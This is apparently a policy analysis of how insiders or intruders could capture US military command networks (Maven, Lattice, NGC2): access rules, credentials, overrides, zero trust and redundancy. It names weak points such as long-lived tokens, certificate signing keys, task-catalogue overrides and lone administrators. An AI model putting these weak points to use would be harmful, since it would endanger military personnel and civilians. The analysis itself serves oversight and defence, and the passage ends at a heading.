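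More of the services are adopting Maven. The Marine Corps bought a service-wide licence in September 2025. It told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts from 1 October 2026, limited to the networks each person may use, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes plans for a standard eight-hour course and says that Maven automates tasks soldiers used to do on older command-post software. The Pentagon is also extending Maven to the National Guard Bureau, and the Coast Guard included it in a modernisation plan in November, as Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. These last two expansions deserve more attention than they get, because the Guard and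 the Coast Guard routinely operate inside the United States and among its citizens.

### Copies abroad

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to a statement from the alliance's communications agency (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system became fully operational on 22 June 2026. It runs on NATO servers in NATO data centres and supports models from Meta and the French company Mistral, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. More than 50 applications were built for it during 2025.

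Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* that the Polish version will be called Saturn. The defence ministry says it will run on the military's own closed infrastructure and that Palantir will have no access to the data, the encryption keys or the system from outside.

An intruder in the Pentagon's Maven would therefore not automatically be inside NATO's or Poland's. Separate servers protect less against a fault or a hidden function in code that all three versions share. The ministry's promise covers remote access but not who inspects the software before the army installs it. Polish servers also don't protect Poland against a group of Poles who capture the system. The minister said that the agreement would benefit every command, from the General Staff to the Territorial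 Defence Forces, so a small group in Warsaw might find a larger share of its country's forces on one platform than a similar group in Washington would.

### Who controls what the users see

A hundred thousand people use Maven, but that number is a poor guide to how many control it. Most users presumably read the map, add reports, move items through the queue or, if their role allows, approve a strike. Controlling the whole system involves other tasks: creating accounts and setting their rights, writing the translation rules, choosing which vision and language models run, adjusting how the software ranks weapons, and releasing updates. The number of people who can do each of these is not public. They work for the AI office, for Palantir and other contractors, and, at least until the handover, for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has also produced the vision models.

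Having so many users makes some kinds of capture harder. A captor who forged the map would have to fool thousands of people, some of them in the places it shows. Stanley told Congress that hundreds of users can work on shared data at once, so someone might soon notice an odd entry. Users and local commands can also build their own tools, which spreads some of the control. But if a captor only wanted to read the network, users would have nothing to notice. They would also be little help against a false target shown only to the few people who have to approve it, because what users see depends on their role.

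Accounts differ on who owns Maven. The Marine Corps calls it a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform holding the department's data. Stanley calls it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", and says he would generally rather pay for a licence to commercial software than own it. Both descriptions can be true if the government owns the data and the installation while Palantir owns the code. In that case, the Pentagon can decide who gets an account but depends on Palantir to change what the software does.

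## How does Lattice share data and tasks, and what has the Army built on it?

Maven was developed in headquarters, while Anduril's Lattice runs closer to the weapons, on towers, drones, vehicles and command posts. These can exchange data without a central server, so a captor would have no single machine to seize. But somebody still has to issue credentials, release software and decide who may task a weapon, and far fewer people have those powers than have access to the data.

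### A drone appears on the map

When a surveillance tower at a military base spots a small drone, the tower's own computer processes the sensor data first. According to Anduril's *Principles*, the company's first Sentry towers recognised objects in camera images and combined sensor readings on the spot, without a human operator. Anduril calls this approach "local-first", meaning that engineers write software assuming the network will sometimes be slow or unavailable.

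The tower's software then describes the drone in a shared record, or "entity". Anduril's *Entities overview* requires every record to have a unique identifier, a flag showing whether it is live, an expiry time and the name of the program that created it. Other details depend on the object, and for the drone the tower might add a position, the type "UAV" and a disposition such as friendly or hostile. Lattice classes the drone as a "track", because the force doesn't control it. The force's own interceptor is an "asset", which can accept tasks. Users can also draw shapes on the map, such as zones that autonomous vehicles must avoid.

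Most records disappear unless a program renews them. The sample code in Anduril's *Integrate an agent* renews a friendly drone's record every five seconds and sets it to expire a minute after each renewal, so a drone that crashes will soon disappear from the map.

The tower sends its record only to the local node, a computer running Lattice, and the network copies it to other nodes. An older edition of Anduril's *Entities overview* explains that each node keeps its own copy of the common operating picture and that the copies gradually come to match. A node can be a vehicle, a command post or a single soldier, according to company text published by ASDNews (2026), and Anduril equipped a whole brigade's combat vehicles in ten days in early 2026. If a missile destroys one of these edge nodes (local computers near the fighting), the others still have their copies and can keep working.

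Lattice distributes forged data as efficiently as real data. Users can "override" certain parts of a record, even one that somebody else's sensor created, and the change appears on other nodes. Anduril's example is an operator who marks a track as hostile after following the standard procedure. Someone with a stolen account might mark a civilian aircraft as hostile. Administrators can also filter which records reach which nodes. They need this power to protect secrets, but a dishonest administrator could use it to hide a drone from the unit it was approaching.

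### Sending the interceptor

To deal with the drone, an operator selects the interceptor on the screen, chooses a type of task, sets the drone as the task's objective and presses "Execute Task". A service called Task Manager routes the task to the interceptor. The interceptor's software reports in turn that it has received the task, acknowledges it, will comply, is executing it, and has succeeded or failed.

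The tasks can be lethal. An older guide, Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, lists searching an area, shadowing an object, releasing a payload and "Strike". A strike task can specify the payload, time of impact, angle of approach and release altitude. The guide doesn't identify the weapons that accept such tasks.

Lattice sends an asset only the types of task listed in that asset's "task catalogue", so a camera tower should never receive an order to strike. Anduril's *Listen for tasks* says that an operator or a program can change the catalogue with an override, which weakens this safeguard. An override can't add a capability that the hardware lacks, but it might restore a function that somebody had deliberately switched off on an armed drone.

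The interceptor can also reject a task. Anduril advises developers to have the software check that the asset can do what the task requires, for example that the requested values are within its limits. This check only tests ability, so an unlawful order can easily pass it. Anduril's *Tasks overview* notes that the recipient of a task can also be a human, who can refuse for any reason.

Cancelling a task may not work either. The asset's software can accept or reject an operator's request to cancel, and in Anduril's sample code it can reject a request because the task is already active. This is sensible for a missile in its last seconds of flight, but it means that an officer who spots a false order may be too late to stop it.

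In Anduril's walk-through, once an operator presses the button, the task goes to the interceptor without anyone else's approval. The walk-through is a lesson for programmers, and an armed force can add its own approvals. During an exercise in Hawaii in February 2026, soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division still received fire missions at a fire direction centre, where artillery troops process such orders. They were using a rival company's prototype, so the exercise doesn't show how many people a Lattice task will pass through before it reaches a gun.

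### Who holds the keys

A program needs credentials to connect to Lattice. Anduril's *Authenticate* tells developers to get them from an Anduril representative, except for practice environments. The usual credential is a long-lived token, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who stole a copy could pose as the program until the token expired or someone replaced it. Anduril's *Changelog* (2026) announced short-lived tokens in January, with more control over permissions, but the company still describes them as a beta feature that few live systems use.

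A node that is cut off from the internet may hold all the data it needs to fight alone, but it still has to prove that it is genuine. It does so with a certificate, a digitally signed file that confirms a computer's identity. Anduril's *Connect to offline environments* explains that a private Anduril authority signs these certificates and that customers get the file needed to check them from the company. Anyone who gained control of the authority's signing key could therefore make an impostor node look genuine.

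Central control over who joins the network is useful because, in a war, the enemy will capture some vehicles with working nodes inside. If every node could admit new members, the enemy could use one stolen truck to add many more nodes. A central authority can limit the damage by refusing to renew the truck's credentials. It would be safer still if two organisations had to agree before the authority issued any credentials, but it isn't public whether any Lattice customer requires that.

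Anduril wrote these guides for outside developers, and the Army may issue identities to its own soldiers differently. In 2025, an internal memo criticised the security of the Army's first Lattice-based prototype.

Less is public about software updates. The closest evidence is the U.S. Army's announcement *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), under which Anduril and Palantir are responsible for "associated software deployment tools" on the Army's new network. It doesn't specify whether an Army official has to sign each release before soldiers' machines install it. An update can spread the same flaw to every node, even if the nodes could otherwise survive on their own.

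According to Anduril's guides, operators can create tasks for a weapon from Lattice's own screen or from another company's. Each task records who created it, and operators can monitor all tasks from one place. Both features would help to catch an intruder who behaved oddly. They would do less against someone using a stolen account, because the tasks would carry the real owner's name, and nothing against a commander misusing their own account.

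### Four layers, two prototypes

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the largest known military project to use Lattice. It replaces separate systems for artillery, supply, airspace and other functions with applications that share data. The Army divides the project into four layers, each under its own programme manager. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) totals the Army's fiscal 2026 funding request for each layer.

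| Layer | Purpose | Request, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Gives soldiers maps and command tools | $215 million |
| Data | Supplies every application from a common source | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Provides computers, storage and cloud services | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Moves information by radio, satellite and other links | $1,742 million |

The data layer receives about 4 per cent of the money, yet the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) calls it "the heart of NGC2". An enemy who wants to deny the Army the network will attack the radios and satellite links, which receive most of the money. The data layer is a better target for falsifying the network's data, because every application reads from it.

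The Army began with two versions of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). In July 2025 it gave a team led by Anduril $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado over 11 months (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). A second team, led by Lockheed Martin, worked with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Anduril's team designed its data layer from scratch, while Lockheed's built on a network that the Army had recently modernised (Pomerleau, *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, 2026).

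On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions. The layer combines Lattice with Foundry, Palantir's software for organising data, and a platform from a smaller company, Raft. Raft's platform keeps the registries of data and services and converts data between formats. Lockheed still leads the installation of the complete network in the 25th Division, but the Army did not choose its data layer. Williams (2026) reported in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* that the Army wanted to align the divisions by the end of 2026.

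About 10,000 soldiers then tried out the 4th Division's version in the Mojave Desert in July. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, judged the system "ready, but not done". Soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. But DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The division also had new drones that were not yet connected to NGC2.

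These faults may offer some accidental protection. Soldiers who expect the screen to fail have a reason to keep practising with voice radio and paper maps, and those skills would also help them if the screen showed false information. They will probably practise less as the equipment improves.

### A contract with a very high ceiling

The Army bought the data layer under a much larger contract with Anduril. In March 2026, that contract replaced more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements for the company's products (U.S. Army, 2026). It could last ten years and be worth up to $20 billion, though the Army has not committed to spending that much. It covers hardware as well as software, and other agencies can use it. The general in charge of the military's joint counter-drone task force called it a basis for command and control in defending the homeland, so Lattice's future users include people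 who operate inside the United States.

The Army promised in March that the contract would not replace competition on future programmes. Whether it kept that promise in June is debatable. It had tested two designs for ten months, which is more competition than many military programmes get. But it announced no price for the data layer, and it cited feedback from both divisions without giving a comparison of the two designs.

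On 30 September the Army gave Anduril an order worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, with $162.8 million for the first period, to bring the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions across the Pacific, some of them thousands of miles apart. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) also reports that III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving NGC2's basic layers in September.

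### Eleven divisions by 2032

The Army's tentative goal is to have all four layers in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, which would cover most of the regular Army's large formations. GAO found in August 2026 that the Army could not tell whether this was achievable. The Army had schedules only through fiscal 2027 and had not worked out which units would get the network in each later year. It also had no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost.

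Officials told GAO that equipping the 4th Division cost more than $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, not counting the corps headquarters, maintenance or replacements, although lighter divisions should be cheaper. GAO recommended a detailed schedule and a full cost estimate, and the Pentagon accepted both.

GAO audited schedules and costs and did not examine who could take control of the network, but its findings bear on that question. Most of the Army does not yet depend on the common data layer and may not for years, so someone who captured it in December 2026 would reach only a few formations. The Army also has time to decide who should hold the signing keys before the layer becomes too widespread to change easily. However, the software could spread well ahead of the official goal. Joe Welch, who is in charge of buying command systems, said in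 July that supplying data and applications to higher headquarters was more straightforward than equipping front-line units with radios and computers. Headquarters may therefore be using the shared layer long before the troops they command.

### What the Army gave up

The two prototypes did little to check each other because each served a different division, but this separation limited how far any one captor could reach. Someone who corrupted Anduril's data layer would have reached the 4th Division but not the 25th. A data layer shared by the whole Army removes that limit unless each division has its own administrators and keys.

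The Army also gave up a working alternative in Lockheed's version. Officials told GAO that using several vendors let the Army revisit its choices. Lockheed's engineers will now gain experience installing Anduril's product instead of improving their own. If the Army lost confidence in Anduril in 2030, it could not simply extend Lockheed's version to the other divisions, as it could have done in early 2026.

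There are serious arguments against using two data layers, and some of them concern security. Two layers mean twice as much code to inspect, and the software that translates between them is another place to tamper with data. Two divisions that can't easily read each other's maps are also more likely to shell each other. One well-guarded layer is probably better than two neglected ones against most of the dangers an army faces.

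The Army responds to worries about dependence by saying that NGC2 is open. More than 60 companies contribute to it, and the Army adds and drops suppliers as it goes. According to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026), the Army gave nine companies a total of $93.6 million in October to write applications, all of which will run on the data layer that Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks have built with the Army. Anduril agrees with the principle of openness, and wrote in October that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software.

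The claim is fair for applications. If a planning tool is poor, the Army can replace it without rebuilding everything beneath it. That protects the Army from bad products and high prices but does little against false data. If someone marks a civilian aircraft as hostile in the data layer, applications from two different companies will both show it as hostile, and even a careful officer who compares them may be falsely reassured.

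Outside companies are also less independent than the word "open" implies. An Anduril executive told Breaking Defense (2024) that a new developer kit would let others build on Lattice "without relying on Anduril". They can write the software without asking Anduril, but they need credentials to connect it to a live system, and Anduril's guide tells them to get those from the company. Each new application also gives an intruder another set of credentials to steal.

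A harder test of openness would be whether the Army could replace the data layer itself. Another company might be able to build a substitute if Anduril published the full format of its records and the Army owned the keys. For now, though, the Army plans to keep the data layer the same across formations and vary the applications, computers and radios.

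## Do compartments and access rules limit what one insider can reach?

A common data layer may hold most of what a force knows, but no ordinary user should be able to open all of it. Compartmentalization divides data and powers so that one person or account can reach only a part. Some barriers are physical, such as separate cables and computers for secret work. Others are rules that software applies whenever somebody requests a record. These barriers keep ordinary users within their duties fairly well, but they do much less to stop the administrators who set them up.

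### Separate networks and the gates between them

The Pentagon keeps unclassified, secret and top-secret work on different networks. Much of the secret work runs on SIPRNet and top-secret intelligence on JWICS, and a user needs a clearance and an account for each. The Pentagon's inspector general puts the total at more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments (DoW OIG, 2026). A captor needs only the few that carry targets and orders, so the separation gives less protection than a reader might infer from that total.

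Data still have to cross between networks. A drone's position may start on an unclassified network and end up on a secret targeting map. On the way, it passes through a guarded gateway, a computer that typically accepts only certain formats, checks each file's label and contents, and blocks any file that fails these checks.

Gateways can also separate units that work at the same classification level. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton heads the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's shared networks. In his design, a corps commander may accept risky data inside the corps's own area, but anything sent to the rest of SIPRNet must pass through a "security appliance". Stanton said he would not otherwise let a commander's "dirty data" through (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*).

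Separating systems seems to have limited the damage from a breach of the Air Force's Cloud One platform that came to light in November 2026. *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (Associated Press, in SecurityWeek, 2026) reported no effect on classified or mission-critical systems, though the investigation was still open.

Classification can still let a user with a low clearance put false data into more highly classified files, however, because its designers mainly wanted to keep secrets in. In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working for the Air Force, wrote its rules down as mathematics. Every user and every file has a level. A user may read a file only if the user's level is at least as high as the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the user's. These rules prevent users from reading secrets above their level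 or copying secrets to a lower level, but they allow users to write to files at higher levels.

A few years later Kenneth Biba reversed both rules to protect accuracy instead of secrecy, so that doubtful data could not flow into trusted files. A targeting network can't fully follow both sets of rules if it uses the same levels for each, because its secret map has to take in reports from lower levels. Gateways are the practical compromise, but they can check a report's format and label much more easily than its truth.

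### One request, granted and refused

The simplest way to divide access within a network is by role, so everyone in the artillery cell gets what artillery staff need. Access by attribute allows finer control because the software also checks things such as the user's unit, the state of the computer and the labels on the data.

"Zero trust" applies such checks continually. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) defines it as a set of principles under which organisations verify everything that tries to reach their systems. Older networks mostly checked users on entry and trusted them after that. A zero-trust network keeps re-checking the user's identity, device and circumstances, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF Zero Trust*.

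Suppose an artillery sergeant picks up a tablet and asks for the record of an enemy radar. (The case is invented, and real rules are longer.) The request goes to a "policy enforcement point", software that sits between users and data. It looks up the sergeant's clearance, job and division, confirms that the tablet belongs to the Army and has current software, and reads the labels on the record. The rule might be:

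*Allow if the clearance is at least as high as the label, and the job is artillery or intelligence, and the division is the one responsible for the area, and the tablet is up to date.*

All four conditions hold, so the software opens the record and logs the sergeant's name, the record and the time. Ten minutes later the sergeant asks for the plan of a raid, which is also secret but is restricted to eight named planners. The software refuses, even though the person and the tablet are the same. If the rules let artillery staff read the radar's record but only intelligence staff change it, the software would also stop the sergeant from marking the radar as destroyed. The log includes refusals too, and a security officer who saw twenty of them at three in the morning would have good reason to call the unit.

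### What the person who writes the rules can do

An administrator can get around these checks by editing the information they rely on. He can add the sergeant to the list of planners, remove the label from the raid plan, add an exception to the rule for one account, or create an account for a sergeant who doesn't exist. In each case the software works correctly, and the log shows an authorised user opening a permitted record.

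An ordinary user who abuses his access gets a record or two, but an administrator can change the permissions that decide every later request, for as many accounts as he likes. If he also manages the logs, he may be able to delete the evidence. If the strike-approval role is just another entry in the same directory, he can assign it to himself or an accomplice.

The usual remedy is separation of duties. One administrator proposes a change, a second approves it, and a different team keeps the logs where neither can alter them. To estimate the benefit, suppose a network has 50 administrators, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing to help a captor. There is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one is willing, but only about a 9 per cent chance that at least two are, and those two would still have to find each other. The estimate fails if one superior can appoint or threaten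 both administrators, or if the second approves changes without checking them.

The Pentagon has trouble enforcing these limits in its department-wide identity system, which holds accounts and helps decide what each may reach. In November 2026 DISA asked companies for a prototype to replace it. DISA admitted that current procedures cause problems with role separation (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). It was writing mainly about financial controls, but it also named a threat to the supply chain. The sergeant's case depends on evaluating attributes as circumstances change, which older parts of the system can't do.

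The replacement will serve both unclassified and secret networks. DISA describes the identity system as the gateway that "governs all downstream security decisions". As with Lattice's certificates, central control has a security benefit, because a single directory lets the Pentagon cut off all of a spy's accounts at once. But anyone who controlled the directory could gain access to thousands of networks that otherwise look separate. The directory is therefore a better candidate for a single point of capture than any map or database it protects.

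### Snowden, Teixeira and the people who maintain the systems

Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, copied many classified files in Hawaii before he left for Hong Kong in May 2013. The House intelligence committee later said he took about 1.5 million, a figure his supporters dispute. In response to the breach, the agency's director promised a two-person rule for administrators, a form of separation of duties.

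Ten years later the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting secret documents to an online chat group. He maintained network equipment for an intelligence unit, which required a top-secret clearance, and he used that clearance to read about the war in Ukraine and much else that he had no need to know. The Air Force's inspector general found that superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence more than once and had not properly reported it, so a warning may not stop an insider even when it reaches a person.

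Auditors had already found poor control of administrators on JWICS, the top-secret network that Teixeira used. In 2018 they told the Army's intelligence command to check that each user with administrator powers still needed them. DoD OIG's *Followup to DODIG-2018-068* (2019) concluded that the command's actions since then had not improved its controls. The command then agreed to quarterly reviews.

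Older command systems were not reliably better guarded than the integrated networks replacing them. The Global Command and Control System–Joint shows military operations to the president and senior commanders. MeriTalk reported that at seven sites examined for a 2020 audit report, officials had put in place only nine of 17 required security controls. The missing controls included account management.

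Snowden and Teixeira both read data, but nobody has shown that either man moved a unit, forged a target or altered an order. Their cases are strong evidence that technical staff can read far beyond their duties, but weak evidence about the other degrees of capture. The known cases are also biased toward leaks, because leakers publish what they take, while an administrator who quietly changed a few records would have every reason to keep silent.

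### The Army's warning about its own network

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, was the authorizing official for the first NGC2 prototype. On 5 September 2025, about two months after the Army hired Anduril's team to build it, he wrote in a memo about its security that "we cannot control who sees what", according to Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. He added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

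Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data on the platform, whatever their clearance or need, and the platform did not log what they did. It also hosted applications from outside companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access.

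Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes further passages in which Chiulli warned that the platform was vulnerable to insiders as well as to outside attacks and accidental data spills. Chiulli thought there was a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

The prototype apparently had neither the rule nor the log, so the sergeant could have opened the raid plan and nobody could have found out later who had read it. The published passages don't make clear whether any user could also change any record. If so, someone could have falsified the map with no record of who did it.

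Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the programme office and the vendor to sort and reduce the risks (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). He told Reuters in early October that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities.

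Anduril has a fair point about timing. Early prototypes are often insecure, and an internal review is useful if it finds the faults before thousands of soldiers depend on them. Palantir's answer covers less than it seems to, because a platform without coding flaws can still show everything to everyone if its operators haven't set up access rules. Garciga's account of the applications is reassuring but doesn't establish how far the Army had fixed access and logging. That same month Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, then in charge of the Army staff's network policy, still spoke of access by attribute as something the Army wanted to achieve. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes him asking how to "tag, and label" the data, which is necessary before rules can control who may read what.

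By August 2026 the Army could describe many more checks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the network, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. The Army shuts out companies that can't meet its requirements. Army Cyber Command has assessed NGC2's defences during the system's tests over the past year. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while people investigated.

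These checks address the complaint about unvetted software well, and the quarantine shows that someone can now see at least part of what happens on the network. Their effect on human insiders is less clear, because officials did not explain which users could read which data or whether one administrator could change the rules alone. The quarantine tool is also worth guarding, since anyone who controls it could cut a division off from a working application.

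The rules also have to be usable in combat, which limits how strict they can be. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once while other checks run in the background. This was probably the right choice, because people who can't get through the security will write the password on the tablet. But it makes security depend more on the background checks if someone picks up an unlocked tablet.

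The Army expanded its use of NGC2 while some weaknesses remained. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps was the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new process for equipping units. An official quoted by the U.S. Army in August argued that the biggest risk to national defence was moving too slowly.

### The pull towards combining data

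Compartments can keep information from people who need it. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had held pieces of the plot without putting them together, and urged them to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". The same problem arises in a battle network, where there is less time to share information. An intercepted call might reveal where a missile launcher will be in twenty minutes, but an artillery unit that can't receive the warning can't act on it.

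The Pentagon's AI office is working to remove one of the oldest divisions, between data held under Title 10 of the United States Code, which governs the armed forces, and data held under Title 50, which covers much of the law on intelligence. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that two projects, Open Arsenal and Project GRANT, were "breaking down barriers" between the two. He also described the War Data Platform, a new department-wide data system, as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence.

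Besides protecting secrets, the barrier between the titles supports the special limits on how intelligence agencies collect and use information about Americans, and their separate oversight in Congress. Stanley was describing operations abroad, and combining the data doesn't repeal any of those limits. But having intelligence about people on the same platform as the forces would help someone planning to use those forces at home. In a combined store, labels and rules have to enforce the limits, and an administrator can change those more easily than a separate network.

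Combined data can also reveal more than any single record. Fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and railway bookings may each be harmless, but together they can show which brigade is about to move. A rule that checks one record at a time will miss this. ExecutiveGov describes an Army procedure for judging such risks, which identifies what the data expose, sets out how to protect them and provides for later monitoring. AI assistants make the problem harder. If an assistant has wider access than its user, its summary may include facts from records the user could not have opened directly. Stanley reported that staff had already deployed more than 60,000 AI agents through the department's general AI platform.

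Data can be combined and still compartmented. With good labels, a single store could give a sergeant radar data while withholding plans for a raid, and a combined log might reveal snooping that would go unnoticed across fifteen separate logs. The Pentagon's plan to share more data while checking every request therefore makes sense, provided the checks are introduced as quickly as the sharing expands.

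Compartments and access rules may not limit what one insider can reach. The Pentagon has given itself until 30 September 2027 to complete the 91 activities that make up its "target level" of zero trust. The first activity in DoD CIO's *DoD Zero Trust Activities* is an inventory of users that identifies which ones are privileged. In February 2025 the department's 58 components had completed 14 per cent of the target activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). The strategy was then about 27 months old and the deadline 31 months away, so the components had to work more than five times as fast to meet it. Large projects often speed up near the end, but an increase of that size would still be difficult.

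Later accounts are cautious. In Defense One (2025), Randy Resnick, who then led the zero trust effort, said components would need "every bit" of the roughly 24 months remaining. DAF CIO's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* mentions slow decisions and unclear criteria for when an activity is complete. DISA was still seeking its identity prototype ten months before the deadline. Stanton warned in November 2026 that it "is a dream" to give a combatant command such a complex system without trained operators and expect it to work.

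Meeting the deadline would also leave a large gap, because the 91 activities cover ordinary IT systems, not weapon systems. DefenseScoop reported that, in late 2025, officials were still planning to extend the strategy to them. A headquarters could therefore check every request on its own network and still send orders to a weapon that accepts any correctly formatted message.

### Which degrees of capture the rules hinder

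Compartments are best at stopping ordinary users from reading records outside their compartments. An analyst who can open one division's records cannot take the whole Army's, and a good log makes it risky to snoop even in records the analyst is allowed to open. The Snowden and Teixeira cases show that this protection is much weaker for technical staff.

Issuing orders should be harder still for an ordinary user, because few accounts need the right to approve a strike. An administrator may be able to grant that right, though with separation of duties he would need an accomplice. A lawful commander already has it, so the rules don't stop him from issuing orders.

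Falsification is harder to prevent with access rules, because many people need to change the map to do their jobs, and permissions can't distinguish a deliberate false entry from a mistake. Compartments can at least confine a false entry to one area, and a log can show who made it. Compartments do less to limit engineers who write the translation rules or supply the software. ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service Forward Secures DISA Authorization* reports that the Pentagon has cleared the same set of Palantir products for sensitive unclassified data and for secret data, in the cloud and on computers near the fighting. The same company therefore supplies the code at both levels, even though the data are kept separate.

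Denial is the degree of capture that zero trust could make easier. Dividing a network limits how much of it one saboteur can switch off, but when every request needs approval, whoever controls the approvals can refuse them. On an older network, users who had already logged in might have kept working. A captor inside the identity system could lock out a headquarters that opposed him, leave a friendly one connected, and blame the difference on a technical fault.

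## Does redundancy guard against capture, or only against breakdown?

Military planners expect to lose equipment in a war, so they buy spares and connect units by more than one route. This redundancy is their usual answer to the charge that an integrated network has a single point of failure, and it is a good answer if the enemy wants to stop the network. But an enemy who takes control of the network gets the spares too, just as someone who took control of GPS would get its spare satellites. Spares hinder him only if they are independent of the system he has captured, or if several of them must agree before a weapon acts.

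### What the spares are

Radio and satellite links are the parts most exposed to attack. If a fast link goes down, a headquarters can switch to a slower one. Mark Seip, who wanted units to plan for being cut off, expects repeated data "brownouts" while staff set up these slower links, according to AFCEA's *Probing the Fragility of JADC2*. Forces in the western Pacific have few alternatives to satellites because the distances are so great. Chris Dougherty, a former Pentagon adviser, thinks China is less likely to destroy satellites wholesale than it was fifteen years ago, because its own economy now depends on them, but it could still jam or dazzle them. In 2022 General Crall, then responsible for JADC2's technology, called the existing network too fragile for the job.

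Edge nodes keep part of the network working near the fighting when units there can't reach the central servers. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon's AI office installed nodes linked to Maven with forward units, and in May Stanley told Congress that four more were on their way to Central Command's region. He also described a plan for three sizes of data centre. National centres would draw at least 100 megawatts and regional ones at least 10. The smallest, "data centers in a box", would draw up to one megawatt, and troops could move them by truck, train or ship and run them with no outside connection.

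When all of this fails, soldiers can go back to voice radio, paper maps, field telephones and couriers. These cost little, but soldiers must practise with them to use them well. Seip worried that training for lost communications was one item on a long checklist and often got little time. GAO has found a similar weakness across the federal government, where agencies do not always plan for interruptions or test the plans they have.

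### Three copies of one server

Suppose a network has three copies of the server that sends orders to weapons, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Redundancy is attractive because the chance of losing every copy can be very small. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

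Now suppose that 10 per cent of compromises have a cause that affects every copy at once, such as a bad update. The chance of a shared compromise is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and the chance of losing all three copies separately adds almost nothing. The network is about a thousand times more likely to lose all three than in the first calculation. This is called common-mode failure, in which several backups fail at once because they share a component or flaw. Adding more copies would hardly help. Improvements in AI hacking could also raise the risk to every copy at once.

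A commander who needs at least one working copy worries about losing all three, but a captor who wants to send orders may need only one. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being captured and weapons accept a valid order from any copy, the captor's chance is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. The spares therefore make the network easier to capture, even though they make it harder to stop. If weapons wait until two of the three copies agree, the captor's chance falls to about 0.03 per cent. The table assumes that the copies are independent.

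| Copies that must agree on an order | Chance a captor can send a false order | Chance a captor can block all orders |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.03 |

Requiring agreement has a drawback, because a captor who can't send orders may still be able to block genuine ones by withholding consent. The protection also depends on the copies being compromised independently. If 10 per cent of compromises affect all three copies, the chance of a false order under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0012, because a single bad update can give the captor a majority.

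Ordinary backups don't require any agreement. A typical backup takes over when the main server stops answering, but a captured server keeps answering, so the backup stays idle. If the backup updates its records by copying the main server, it also copies the false ones, just as Lattice's nodes pass a forged track to each other. Older procedures have the same problem. Soldiers who get out the paper map when the screen goes dark are protected against breakdown, but to have much protection against capture, they would need to compare the map with the screen while the screen still seemed to be working.

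### Thousands of modems, one set of controls

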